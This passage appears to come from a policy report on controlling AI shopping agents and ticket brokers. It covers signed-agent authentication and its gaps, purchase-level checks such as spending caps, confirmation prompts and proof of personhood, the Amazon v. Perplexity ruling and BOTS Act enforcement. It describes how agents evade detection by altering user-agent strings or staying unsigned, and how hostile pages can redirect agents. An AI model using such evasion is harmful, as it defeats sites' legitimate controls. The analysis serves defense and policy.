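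A ticket broker can therefore sign every request correctly. He needs a domain, a key pair and a directory, which cost almost nothing. If the seller blocks his domain, he can set up another. The draft includes nothing to prevent this because it is meant to help honest clients that want sites to recognize them from one visit to the next.

The signature often identifies a service with many customers. Cloudflare's Browser Run is a hosted browser that customers use for their own agents. Cloudflare classes it as an "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service, though Rijo reports that Amazon plans to give customers separate keys. A seller that blocked a shared key because of one broker would also block the service's other customers.

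Authorization is even harder to establish. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent browses through a remote browser run by someone else. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's. The site can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorized the browser to act for it, let alone that Alice wanted to buy anything. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a later specification.

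There is also no quick remedy for a stolen key. The company can remove the key from its directory, but each site keeps accepting it until the site's stored copy expires. The sample directory in the draft allows a copy to last a day. A thief who stole a shopping assistant's key just before tickets for a popular concert went on sale could pose as that trusted assistant for the whole sale.

### Who signs in November 2026

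Cloudflare proposed the scheme in May 2025, and companies had used it for more than a year before the IETF's working group adopted the draft on September 1, 2026. OpenAI signs the requests of ChatGPT's agent. Google signs some requests from some of its agents. In guidance dated May 4, 2026, according to its *Changelog*, it tells sites to keep checking network addresses and user-agent strings as well.

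Meta began signing some requests from Muse, its personal assistant, around October 12, according to Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a company that sells bot detection (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). Segura called the number of signed requests relatively small and concluded that sites still need fingerprinting. DataDome profits from that conclusion, but Google's advice about its own agents also supports it.

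More companies can check signatures than routinely send them. Cloudflare verifies them across its network, and Vercel, Shopify and Stytch support the scheme. Visa and Mastercard built their agent payment systems on the same scheme. This is the most relevant development for purchases, because a card network can require a signature before handling a payment.

Cloudflare's *The age of agents* distinguishes agents that act for end users from bots that do one repetitive job for their owner, and gives signed agents their own category. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against a single abusive account without blocking the whole agent. Cloudflare generates a different identifier for each domain, so two sites can't match identifiers to track a person. However, because each identifier belongs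 to an account, a broker with fifty accounts has fifty identifiers.

Bryan Becker argues in Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that users and sites should keep the same business relationship and security duties when an agent acts between them. Cloudflare announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take proposals for this to standards bodies. Rijo notes that its members are unnamed. The proposals concern agents on remote servers. OpenClaw and other agents that run on the user's own machine are treated separately, and those were the hardest to detect.

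### Agents that don't sign

Most web requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major say a site can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature, because the sender may be a person, an ordinary bot or someone evading detection.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20,000 of a ticket seller's million sessions come from agents, and that three quarters of the agents sign. The seller can recognize 15,000 agents and refuse their payments without inconveniencing a single person. The other 5,000 are somewhere among 985,000 unsigned sessions. If the seller refuses all of those, it turns away 196 people for every agent it stops. With *p* the share of sessions that come from agents and *s* the share of agents that sign, the number of people turned away per agent is

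(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *s*)).

The number of people the seller turns away for each unsigned agent rises as more agents sign, because fewer of the unsigned visitors are agents. It falls as agents make up more of the traffic, and Cloudflare expects that they may soon overtake human browsing. But even if agents accounted for 60% of sessions, the seller would turn away 2.7 people for each unsigned agent.

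A ticket seller could safely refuse unsigned visitors only if people had some other credential to present. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* proposes that sites could issue Private Access Control Tokens to customers they already know from a login or past purchases. Fans would then need a token to buy, and a broker's agent might well be able to use one the broker had obtained.

A ban that affects only signed agents also gives users a reason to prefer unsigned ones. If a seller refuses payment from ChatGPT's agent because it signs its requests, the customer can finish the order with an agent that doesn't. Such a rule would have stopped one of the 30 agents in the index.

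Signing has advantages that may outweigh this. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), slides for an IETF meeting, describes agents as "guilty by association" because anti-abuse systems treat automation as a sign of abuse. Users want their agents to succeed and sites want the users' business, so both gain if honest agents can identify themselves. A ticket seller could let signed agents skip the CAPTCHA while they search and choose seats, then leave the final step to the customer. Most shopping assistants would probably accept that. The broker's agent would stay unsigned, and the seller would have to rely on fingerprinting to detect it. Wang and colleagues found that Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents they tested.

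### Conditions that every buyer has to meet

Cloudflare has itself questioned how much a site gains from separating people from bots: "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." A ticket broker who pays twenty people to click takes as many seats from fans as one who runs twenty agents. A check on the purchase itself applies to both. The seller doesn't need to know what software the buyer uses, and the agent's operator can't switch the check off because it runs on the seller's or the bank's servers.

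| Check | What it requires | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending cap | The order stays below a limit set by the user | Stopping an agent's costly mistakes |
| Fresh confirmation | The account holder approves this particular order | Stopping a mistaken or hijacked agent |
| Payment authentication | The cardholder approves the charge with the bank | The same, and stopping the use of stolen cards |
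| Identity-bound ticket | The person at the door matches the name on the ticket | Making resale unprofitable |
| Proof of personhood | One distinct person stands behind each allowance of tickets | Enforcing a limit per buyer |

The simplest check on the action itself is a spending cap. A $30 limit on the card would have stopped Operator from spending $31 on eggs. Wallets made for agents could have such limits built in. Cloudflare has announced one, according to Search Engine Journal, along with readable names that would show a merchant which organization is behind an agent, but almost none of this works yet. Brokers can set their own caps as high as they like, so only a limit set by the seller can restrain them.

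Fresh confirmation is like the approval prompts in a scaffold, except that the seller or bank controls it. Before the sale goes through, the account holder's phone shows the order, such as "2 seats, Friday, $180", and waits for approval. The approval should be valid for that order only. EU payment rules already require the authentication code for most online card payments to be specific to the amount and the payee. If a hostile web page redirects the agent to a different seller, or changes two seats to twenty, the account holder has a chance to notice.

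The confirmation has to reach the person without passing through the agent. An agent that can read the user's email or text messages can find a code there and type it in. A passkey is harder for the agent to use alone, because it is a cryptographic key stored on the phone and the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint or face. The person may still approve out of habit, as many users of Claude Code seem to do with its permission prompts. Purchases are rarer than programming commands and cost money, so people will probably look at them more carefully.

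Confirmation also changes what the ban forbids. The agent may find the seats and complete the form, but a person must approve the purchase before it takes effect. This addresses the concern that agents will spend money without consent. It does little against brokers, who hold the accounts and will approve every order. Payment authentication has the same limitation, because brokers use their own cards.

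### Making the tickets not worth buying

Evading a control is unprofitable at any volume once *c*, the extra cost per ticket of evading it, exceeds *m*, the profit per ticket. A limit of four tickets per buyer is meant to raise *c*, but how much it does depends on what the seller counts as a buyer. If a buyer is an account with its own phone number, and each account costs $5 to set up, then *c* is $1.25, which barely reduces the hypothetical profit of $50 per ticket.

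Proof of personhood makes extra buyers much more expensive. A person enrolls once with an organization that makes sure nobody enrolls twice, perhaps by checking passports or scanning irises. The person's phone keeps a secret number. In one common design, the phone gives the ticket seller a tag for each concert,

tag = H(secret, concert),

where H is a one-way function like the SHA-256 calculation in Anubis. It also supplies a mathematical proof that the secret belongs to someone enrolled, without revealing whose it is. If the same person tries to buy again for the same concert, the tag is identical, whatever account or card they use. At another concert the tag is different, so sellers can't use the tags to connect the two purchases.

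The proof gives the seller a reliable count of people, which is necessary to enforce a limit of four per person. Neither a trained refusal nor a provider's filter can supply that count. The proof doesn't show that a person is at the keyboard, because an agent can hold the secret and present the proof.

The broker's way round it is to recruit people. Let *q* be the number of tickets allowed per person and *w* the amount the broker pays each recruit. The extra cost per ticket is *c* = *w*/*q*, so the broker makes money as long as

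*w* < *mq*.

With four tickets per person and $50 profit per ticket, the broker can pay each recruit up to $200. Plenty of students would lend their phone for ten minutes for less than that. Cutting the limit to one ticket lowers the maximum to $50, but a family could no longer buy seats together on one account. Unlike opening accounts with a script, recruiting also takes time and leaves witnesses. A broker who wants 200 tickets has to find 50 people before the sale and trust them to hand the tickets over.

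An identity-bound ticket works on *m* instead. The seller puts the buyer's name or photograph on the ticket, and staff compare it with the person who turns up. Suppose a fan would pay a broker *V* for a ticket that is certain to work, the original price is *P* and staff check a share *s* of tickets at the door. A fan who knows the odds will pay at most (1 − *s*)*V*, so the broker's profit per ticket is

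*m* = (1 − *s*)*V* − *P*.

With *V* at $150 and *P* at $100, the broker makes $50 if no tickets are checked and nothing if one in three is checked. A better agent doesn't help the broker, and neither does a recruit, because the ticket carries the recruit's name.

The calculation assumes that fans know about the checks and that staff turn people away when the names don't match. Many venues would hesitate to turn away a fan who has paid $150 in good faith and traveled for three hours. A seller also has to provide for buyers who fall ill. If it lets buyers change the name freely, brokers can too, and the check has no effect. If it takes tickets back and resells them at the original price, honest buyers get their money back and brokers gain nothing by returning theirs. A seller that earns fees on resales would lose income by doing this, so it may need pressure from the law or from artists.

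A seller could measure how well such a check works by comparing the share of seats that reach resale sites before and after introducing it, preferably for similar concerts. The number of blocked attempts is a poor substitute. One ticketing platform reported stopping 40 million a month, but that number could rise because the defenses improved or because bots made more attempts.

### Borrowed approvals and sites without a gate

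A confirmation proves that someone with the right phone approved, but a user can pass that approval on by reading a code out to a friend, forwarding it to an agent or leaving the phone unlocked beside the computer. This is mostly harmless for the user's own purchases, since the user wanted the tickets anyway. It matters when the check is supposed to establish who the buyer is, or that the buyer is an adult. Such a check works better at the door of a concert hall than on the checkout page, because it is harder to pass for someone else in person than to use their code.

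These checks work less well for account opening, another platform action. An email provider can require proof of personhood and allow three accounts per person, and a spammer would then have to recruit people, as a broker does. But the provider has no natural later point at which to check the account holder again, and the spammer may need each account for only an hour.

Bans on open-web access are even harder for a site to enforce. A program that scrapes a news site has no account and makes no purchase for a bank to approve. The forbidden action is loading a page, which the site's owner wants millions of strangers to do freely. The owner can require a login and limit pages per account, but they would lose most readers. Bans on intrusion are harder still to enforce, because the attacker aims to take the actions that the site's checks should prevent, and many small sites have nobody who could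 install a check.

A scraper refused by one site can often find the same text on another, but a broker can get seats for Friday only from the few companies that sell them. Under a local ban, there is nowhere to run an action check.

### Privacy, access and the companies in between

Linking an agent to the person behind it can expose that person. In November 2026 a user of Claude Code discovered that it had sent his email address to outside websites in the user-agent string. According to *Claude Code schickte Mailadressen an Websites* (Cornelißen, 2026), Anthropic had given the model the account's address so that it would stop inventing authors' names in code. Some sites request a contact address from automated visitors, and Claude sometimes supplied that address when it wrote its own commands to fetch pages. The user reported that he then received dozens of scam emails per day. Anthropic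 confirmed the error and added a safeguard.

To avoid such exposure, Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or an automated role, because sites could track a person through a key tied to them. But sellers want to hold the individual user accountable, and Cloudflare's coalition intends to make that possible, so pressure for more personal identifiers will continue. The separate identifiers for each domain partly address this problem. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) goes further, describing a system that lets a site admit wanted bots and limit how often they visit without linking a request to a particular sender.

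Anonymous systems can also expand into identity checks. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* describes tokens whose issuer never learns which token it has given to whom, so nobody can use them to follow a visitor. The article warns that once sites can verify such tokens, they may start to demand more before issuing one, such as a Google account. Cryptography can hide who holds a token, but the issuer can still refuse to give some people one. An identity check reveals little new about a concert ticket buyer, whose name and card the seller already has, but the same check for reading the news would create a record that doesn't exist today.

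Any rule against automation may harm people who rely on assistive software. A behavioral detector may mistake them for bots, and for someone who can't use a mouse, an agent may be the only practical way to fill in a long form. Action checks are better than detection here because the seller doesn't have to judge how a person types, but they can still exclude people. Face scans don't work for some users, others can't enter a six-digit code within 30 seconds, and not everybody has a smartphone or a passport. A seller can reduce the problem by offering several ways to confirm, including one by telephone, and by letting a buyer name a helper. Each alternative gives brokers another route to try, so the seller should apply the same limit per person to all of them.

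Whoever verifies identities for millions of sites also gains power over who can use the web. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that signed requests are the right long-term approach but objects that Cloudflare's version strengthens its business by making it both the arbiter of agents and their gateway to sites. The draft partly addresses this objection by letting any developer with a domain publish keys and any site verify them without an intermediary or a prior agreement.

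Most sites won't do their own verification and will rely on intermediaries such as Cloudflare, which requires an agent's operator to register its key directory before it counts the traffic as verified. If Cloudflare rejected a small developer's registration, the developer could lose access to many sites at once, even if its signatures were valid. Tokens for people could concentrate power in the same way, because the companies with the most logged-in customers would be best placed to issue them. Competing issuers and a right of appeal would help. A ticket seller can avoid much of this dependence by checking at the door that each ticket is in its holder's name, which requires no intermediary.

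## What the law lets platforms and regulators forbid

A ticket seller can set conditions on its checkout page, but it needs the law to fine a broker who gets around them or to make an AI company change its product. Amazon tried to use a US anti-hacking law against the maker of a shopping agent and lost on appeal in August 2026. Federal regulators have a law against ticket bots that turns ten this month, but they enforced it only once before 2025. The European Union's ban on nudification apps targets the companies that supply them.

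### How Amazon v. Perplexity began

The case concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The appeals court judge Milan Smith explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) how the Assistant works. When a user asks it to find an item on Amazon, for example, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser, not Perplexity's servers, exchanges data with Amazon.

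Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter its store, and it repeated this after the launch. Amazon launched its own AI agents the same year, so it had a commercial interest as well as a security one. The main dispute was over Comet not sending a user-agent string to show that the user had switched on an agent. Amazon could have used such a string to block the Assistant. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant at first, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string to get back in.

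Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, indicated that it was a close call, then granted a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, suspended the injunction during the appeal, then threw it out on August 4.

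### The element that failed

A company that sues under the part of the CFAA that Amazon used has to prove five things.

| What the plaintiff must prove | How it applied to Comet | Ninth Circuit's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The defendant intentionally accessed a computer | Perplexity's servers instructed the Assistant while it used Amazon's site | Amazon is unlikely to prove this |
| The defendant had no authorization, or exceeded it | Customers had given permission, but Amazon had refused it | Not decided |
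| The defendant obtained information by doing so | Customers' account information went to Perplexity's servers | Not decided |
| The information came from a protected computer | The term covers any computer used in interstate commerce | Not decided |
| The loss came to at least $5,000 within a year | Amazon's staff spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet | Not decided |

The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. Smith read "whoever" to mean a person or a company and held that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool. The court decided that the customer had used that tool to enter Amazon's computers. It held that Perplexity had received screenshots and sent back instructions, but that those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entry.

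Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website. Amazon replied that the Assistant, unlike Safari, decides what to do next. It does so on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Amazon argued that its actions are Perplexity's. The argument is serious, and the opinion only partly answers it. Perplexity's model may well choose every click between the customer's request and the order.

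The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and its words have the same meaning in a civil suit. On Amazon's reading, a customer who asked Comet to buy toothpaste might have been an accomplice to a federal crime, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended that.

The claim under California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, but the court still asked which person had caused the input.

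### The two precedents

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that displayed a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion, it caused Facebook messages to go to users' friends, and continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA even though its users had agreed to share the promotion.

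Amazon had told Perplexity to stop, as Facebook had told Power Ventures, but Smith distinguished the two cases because the 2016 court had assumed without discussion that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. That court analyzed whether Power Ventures had permission, and its opinion implied that the company had reached Facebook's servers itself.

Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial court decision about a browser extension. The extension recorded the data that Facebook sent to users during normal browsing and passed it to BrandTotal. The judge found that collecting data from a user's computer was different from accessing Meta's computers. The Ninth Circuit didn't adopt the comparison to this extension either, because the Assistant appears to do more than collect data passively.

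### What the court left open

The court limited its ruling to the evidence before it and did not decide whether an agent company might control its software closely enough to access a website's computers itself. That question matters for agents that run in the cloud. When ChatGPT's agent visits a store, the browser runs on a remote server, so the request doesn't come from the customer's computer. A court could more easily find that the company had accessed the store's computers, and *Power Ventures* would be a closer precedent. If courts do distinguish cloud agents from those that run in the user's own browser, the latter will have the strongest legal position. They are also the hardest for a website to detect.

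The ruling also leaves room for tort claims, which seek compensation for a wrongful act. Amazon might argue, for example, that Perplexity induces customers to break their contracts with Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity may still face other legal trouble.

The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on the same page, recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). The facts are murky, but as he reads them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and relayed their requests through many network addresses to avoid blocking. Ticketmaster beat RMG on several legal theories. Under the reasoning in the Perplexity case, it might have had to sue the brokers instead. Goldman expects courts to examine exactly what a software company does to help its users, and he expects this to lead to inconsistent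 results and high legal costs.

Amazon's evidence of harm was weak too. Its witnesses said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which the court found too abstract to count as a serious threat to customers' goodwill. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce the alleged security risks. Only one of the risks he described involved a shopping site, and it wasn't Amazon. A store that could document fraudulent orders or stolen accounts would have a better chance of showing harm, though it would still have to prove access.

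Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling sent the case back to the trial court, where Amazon can still try to prove its claims with more evidence.

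### Blocking an agent and making its maker stop

The ruling supports the principle that a customer who is allowed to shop on Amazon may choose what software to shop with. The court thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology. Without this kind of protection, a large store could threaten prosecution to favor its own shopping agent over a rival's.

Platforms have reason to worry about the ruling against Amazon, but it binds only federal courts in nine states and interprets two computer-access laws on one set of facts. Ticket sellers also have a statute of their own. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

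The ruling doesn't require Amazon to serve the Assistant. Amazon can still refuse requests, show a CAPTCHA or require the customer to confirm each purchase. But for now it can't get a court order under these laws that makes Perplexity keep the Assistant out. This matters because Amazon can't recognize every agent. The Assistant works in the customer's own browser, so Amazon has to detect it by fingerprinting and can block it only when that succeeds.

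A legal order can also achieve what blocking can't, because Perplexity could change Comet for every user at once, whereas Amazon has to update its defenses each time the software changes. But an injunction works best against an identifiable company with an office and money to lose. An order against Perplexity would do nothing about a broker using an open-weight model and a free scaffold.

### Rules in a store's terms

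The court noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Stores have started to address agents in these terms. The eBay user agreement that took effect in February 2026 forbids people from using "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" or any automated process that tries to place an order without human review, unless eBay permits it. Ticketmaster's purchase policy limits the number of tickets and forbids accounts with false information. These rules apply to people and agents alike.

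A store can enforce its terms by canceling an order or closing an account. It could also sue the customer, but few stores will want to do that over a small purchase made by an agent. The customer may never have read the terms, and the AI company may not be a party to them. Goldman worries that people would need to check that they have the right to visit each site before sending an agent there. He also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon when the company has stated its wishes so clearly.

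Terms of service work well on an honest AI company or a careful employer, who can build a store's rule into the software around the model. They do much less to stop a broker, who has many accounts and can replace any that the store closes.

### What the BOTS Act forbids

The US *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (2016), known as the BOTS Act, forbids bypassing a technological measure that an online ticket seller uses to enforce posted ticket limits or maintain the order in which people may buy. According to the FTC's *Better Online Ticket Sales Act*, it is also illegal to sell tickets obtained this way if the person selling them took part in the violation, was able to control it or should have known about it. The law covers concerts, plays, sports and similar events at venues with more than 200 seats.

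The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and the states can bring cases under the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, but consumers can't, as the law firm Kelley Drye notes in *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*. A fan who lost a seat to a broker has to rely on the FTC or a state to act.

Despite its name, the BOTS Act doesn't mention bots. The broker Key Investment Group argued in November 2025 that the Act couldn't apply to the company because it used no bots. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected that argument. The Act applies to "any person", and people working together can do the same harm as software. Senators Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the law, and Ben Ray Luján told the court that they had never meant to limit it to bots.

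The broker also argued that Ticketmaster tolerated and even encouraged its purchases. The judge replied that the law applies regardless of how strictly a ticket seller enforces its rules, and left the facts about Ticketmaster's conduct for later. He let the FTC's case go ahead without deciding whether the broker had broken the law. The Daily Record (2026) reports that the judge also let the broker's suit against the FTC continue.

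On this reading, the BOTS Act gives legal force to an action check. A fan's agent that buys two seats through the normal checkout, within the limit, doesn't violate the Act merely by being an agent. A broker who exceeds the limit by having agents buy through fifty accounts does violate it, as does a broker who hires fifty people to do the same. A fan's agent that solves a CAPTCHA to enter a ticket queue is a harder case, because the CAPTCHA may be a measure that protects the order of purchase.

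Regulators enforcing the Act don't face the problem that defeated Amazon, because they have to show that somebody got round a control, not that the defendant entered a computer. But if a seller sets no limit and no queue, there is no control for the Act to protect.

### Ten years of cases

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the FTC enforced the BOTS Act only once before President Trump's executive order of March 2025. That order told the agency to enforce the Act rigorously, according to the National Law Review's *The FTC BOTS Act*. Four more actions have followed.

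| Date | Defendant | Main allegation | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2021 | Three New York brokers | Used automated software to buy tens of thousands of tickets | Over $31 million in penalties, $3.7 million payable |
| August 2025 | Key Investment Group | Used more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts | Judge refused to dismiss the case |
| September 2025 | Live Nation and Ticketmaster | Let brokers use thousands of fake accounts | Judge refused to dismiss the case |
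| July 2026 | Elite Events | Got round ticket limits for more than 2,400 events | $10.7 million in penalties, $300,000 payable |
| October 2026 | REPS & Co. | Evaded limits while buying 18.5 million tickets since 2022 | Pending |

The 2021 action consisted of three settlements that the FTC announced together. The Justice Department put the penalty for one of the brokers, Just In Time Tickets, at $11.2 million. In both the 2021 action and the Elite Events case, the government suspended most of the penalty because the defendants couldn't pay it.

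The complaints give figures for a broker's business. Dividing the alleged gains by the number of tickets shows how much the gain per ticket varies between concerts.

| Concert | Accounts | Tickets | Tickets per account | Gain per ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor Swift, Allegiant Stadium, 2023 | 49 | 273 | 5.6 | $437 |
| Beyoncé, Kansas City, 2023 | about 1,300 | 7,624 | 5.9 | $109 |
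| Pitbull, Syracuse, 2024 | 700 | 5,430 | 7.8 | $22 |
| Bruce Springsteen, MetLife Stadium, 2023 | 277 | 1,530 | 5.5 | $14 |

The figures for Beyoncé and Pitbull come from *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026), which covers the REPS complaint. The other two come from the Maryland opinion. The court calls the gains revenue, but $14 is so low for a Springsteen ticket that it is probably profit.

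The earlier assumption of $50 profit per ticket falls in the middle of this range. A control that cost brokers $30 per ticket would have stopped the Pitbull and Springsteen purchases and barely affected the other two. For Swift, the broker had 49 accounts, so it didn't need to exceed the six-ticket limit on a typical one. A seller that checked only each account's total would have found little wrong.

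Sources give different figures for how many tickets the Key Investment operation bought between November 2022 and December 2023. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported an allegation that it bought at least 379,776 for nearly $57 million. The court's opinion gives a figure of more than 107,265, which may cover only some of the purchases.

### Did the law reduce bot buying?

None of these cases measures bot purchases before and after the Act, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. Shearer's account of brokers buying in bulk dates from August 2026, almost ten years after the Act. The REPS complaint alleges more than $1.3 billion in ticket purchases since 2022, all after the first BOTS Act settlements. Still, bot buying might have grown even faster without the law, and eight years with one enforcement action show little about what a well-enforced ban could do.

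Penalties matter only if brokers expect to pay them. If regulators catch a broker with probability *r*, and the broker then pays *f* for each ticket bought, the law adds

*r* × *f*

to the expected cost of a ticket. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Elite allegedly bought more than 100,000 tickets. The $300,000 that it has to pay comes to less than $3 per ticket, so even certain capture would hardly have reduced a profit of $50. The full $10.7 million would have come to about $107 per ticket, enough to remove that profit if regulators caught 47% of such brokers. Five federal actions in ten years suggest that the real share is much lower.

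The owners of Elite do not seem to have been afraid of the law. According to the FTC, they appeared in a CBS documentary in April 2025, the month after the executive order, and boasted about their business and the software they used. The settlement may hurt them more through its other terms, which permanently bar them from using several accounts to get round a ticket limit and let them pay for tickets only from accounts in their own names. These terms make it hard for the two men to stay in the business but don't bind their competitors.

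Brokers also seem to rely heavily on human labor. The FTC says that Elite employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets. REPS allegedly hired workers in the Philippines and gave its staff an "Error Bible", a guide to working around Ticketmaster's restrictions. WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) describes the company's accounts as "bots", but people allegedly did much of the work by hand. Brokers may have hired people because of bot detection, or because their labor was cheap enough. AI agents could now do this work for cents per attempt, but a ban that covered only agents would leave brokers free to go back to hiring people.

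The FTC's case against Ticketmaster could change more than another suit against a broker. The agency is seeking civil penalties, and if it wins, ticket sellers would risk a penalty for helping brokers evade ticket limits, which would give them a financial reason to enforce those limits. Houghton (2026), in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*, reports allegations that executives deliberately avoided stronger measures against bots and gave brokers software for managing resales. Ticketmaster earns fees on both the original sale and the resale. It says it enforces ticket limits and isn't liable for what brokers do. In September, a judge refused to dismiss the case, which gives the FTC access to the company's internal records.

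### Banning the supply of a tool

The version of the law that the House of Representatives passed, the *Better On-line Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (2016), would also have banned the sale of certain software for getting around ticket sellers' controls. The FTC's summary of the enacted law mentions no such offense. A ban on sales would have suited a program built to defeat one seller's limits, but it would be much harder to apply to a general AI agent, which needs no special feature to fill in a ticket order.

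The EU has banned the supply of AI nudification apps since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

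The AI Act's prohibitions apply to companies that offer a banned system in the EU, wherever they are based, and to organizations that use one. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A person who uses an AI system for purely private purposes, such as making a fake nude picture of a colleague at home, has no duties under the Act, so any ban on that use has to come from other laws. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize publishing sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent.

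The ban covers tools published for free, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems excludes prohibited ones. A developer who builds an open-weight image model into a nudification app and offers it in Europe would be covered. It is less certain whether the ban covers someone who uploads only the modified weights, because the Act treats a model as a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. The uploader could argue that the weights alone are not a system, though a download page that advertises nudification would weaken that argument.

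General image generators are another difficult case, because their makers don't sell them for nudification but users may be able to use them for it. Whether the ban covers a generator will probably depend on what its supplier did to prevent this use. A company that hosts its model can filter both the requests and the pictures, but a developer can't do this for weights that people have downloaded.

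Against open-weight tools, the ban will probably work mainly through the businesses that help people find and use them. App stores, payment companies and model hubs now have a clear legal reason to refuse a product that advertises nudification. Their refusals could stop many casual users, but not people who already have a copy. Regulators may never identify an anonymous uploader outside Europe, and because the ban is three days old, there are no cases yet to show how hard regulators will try.
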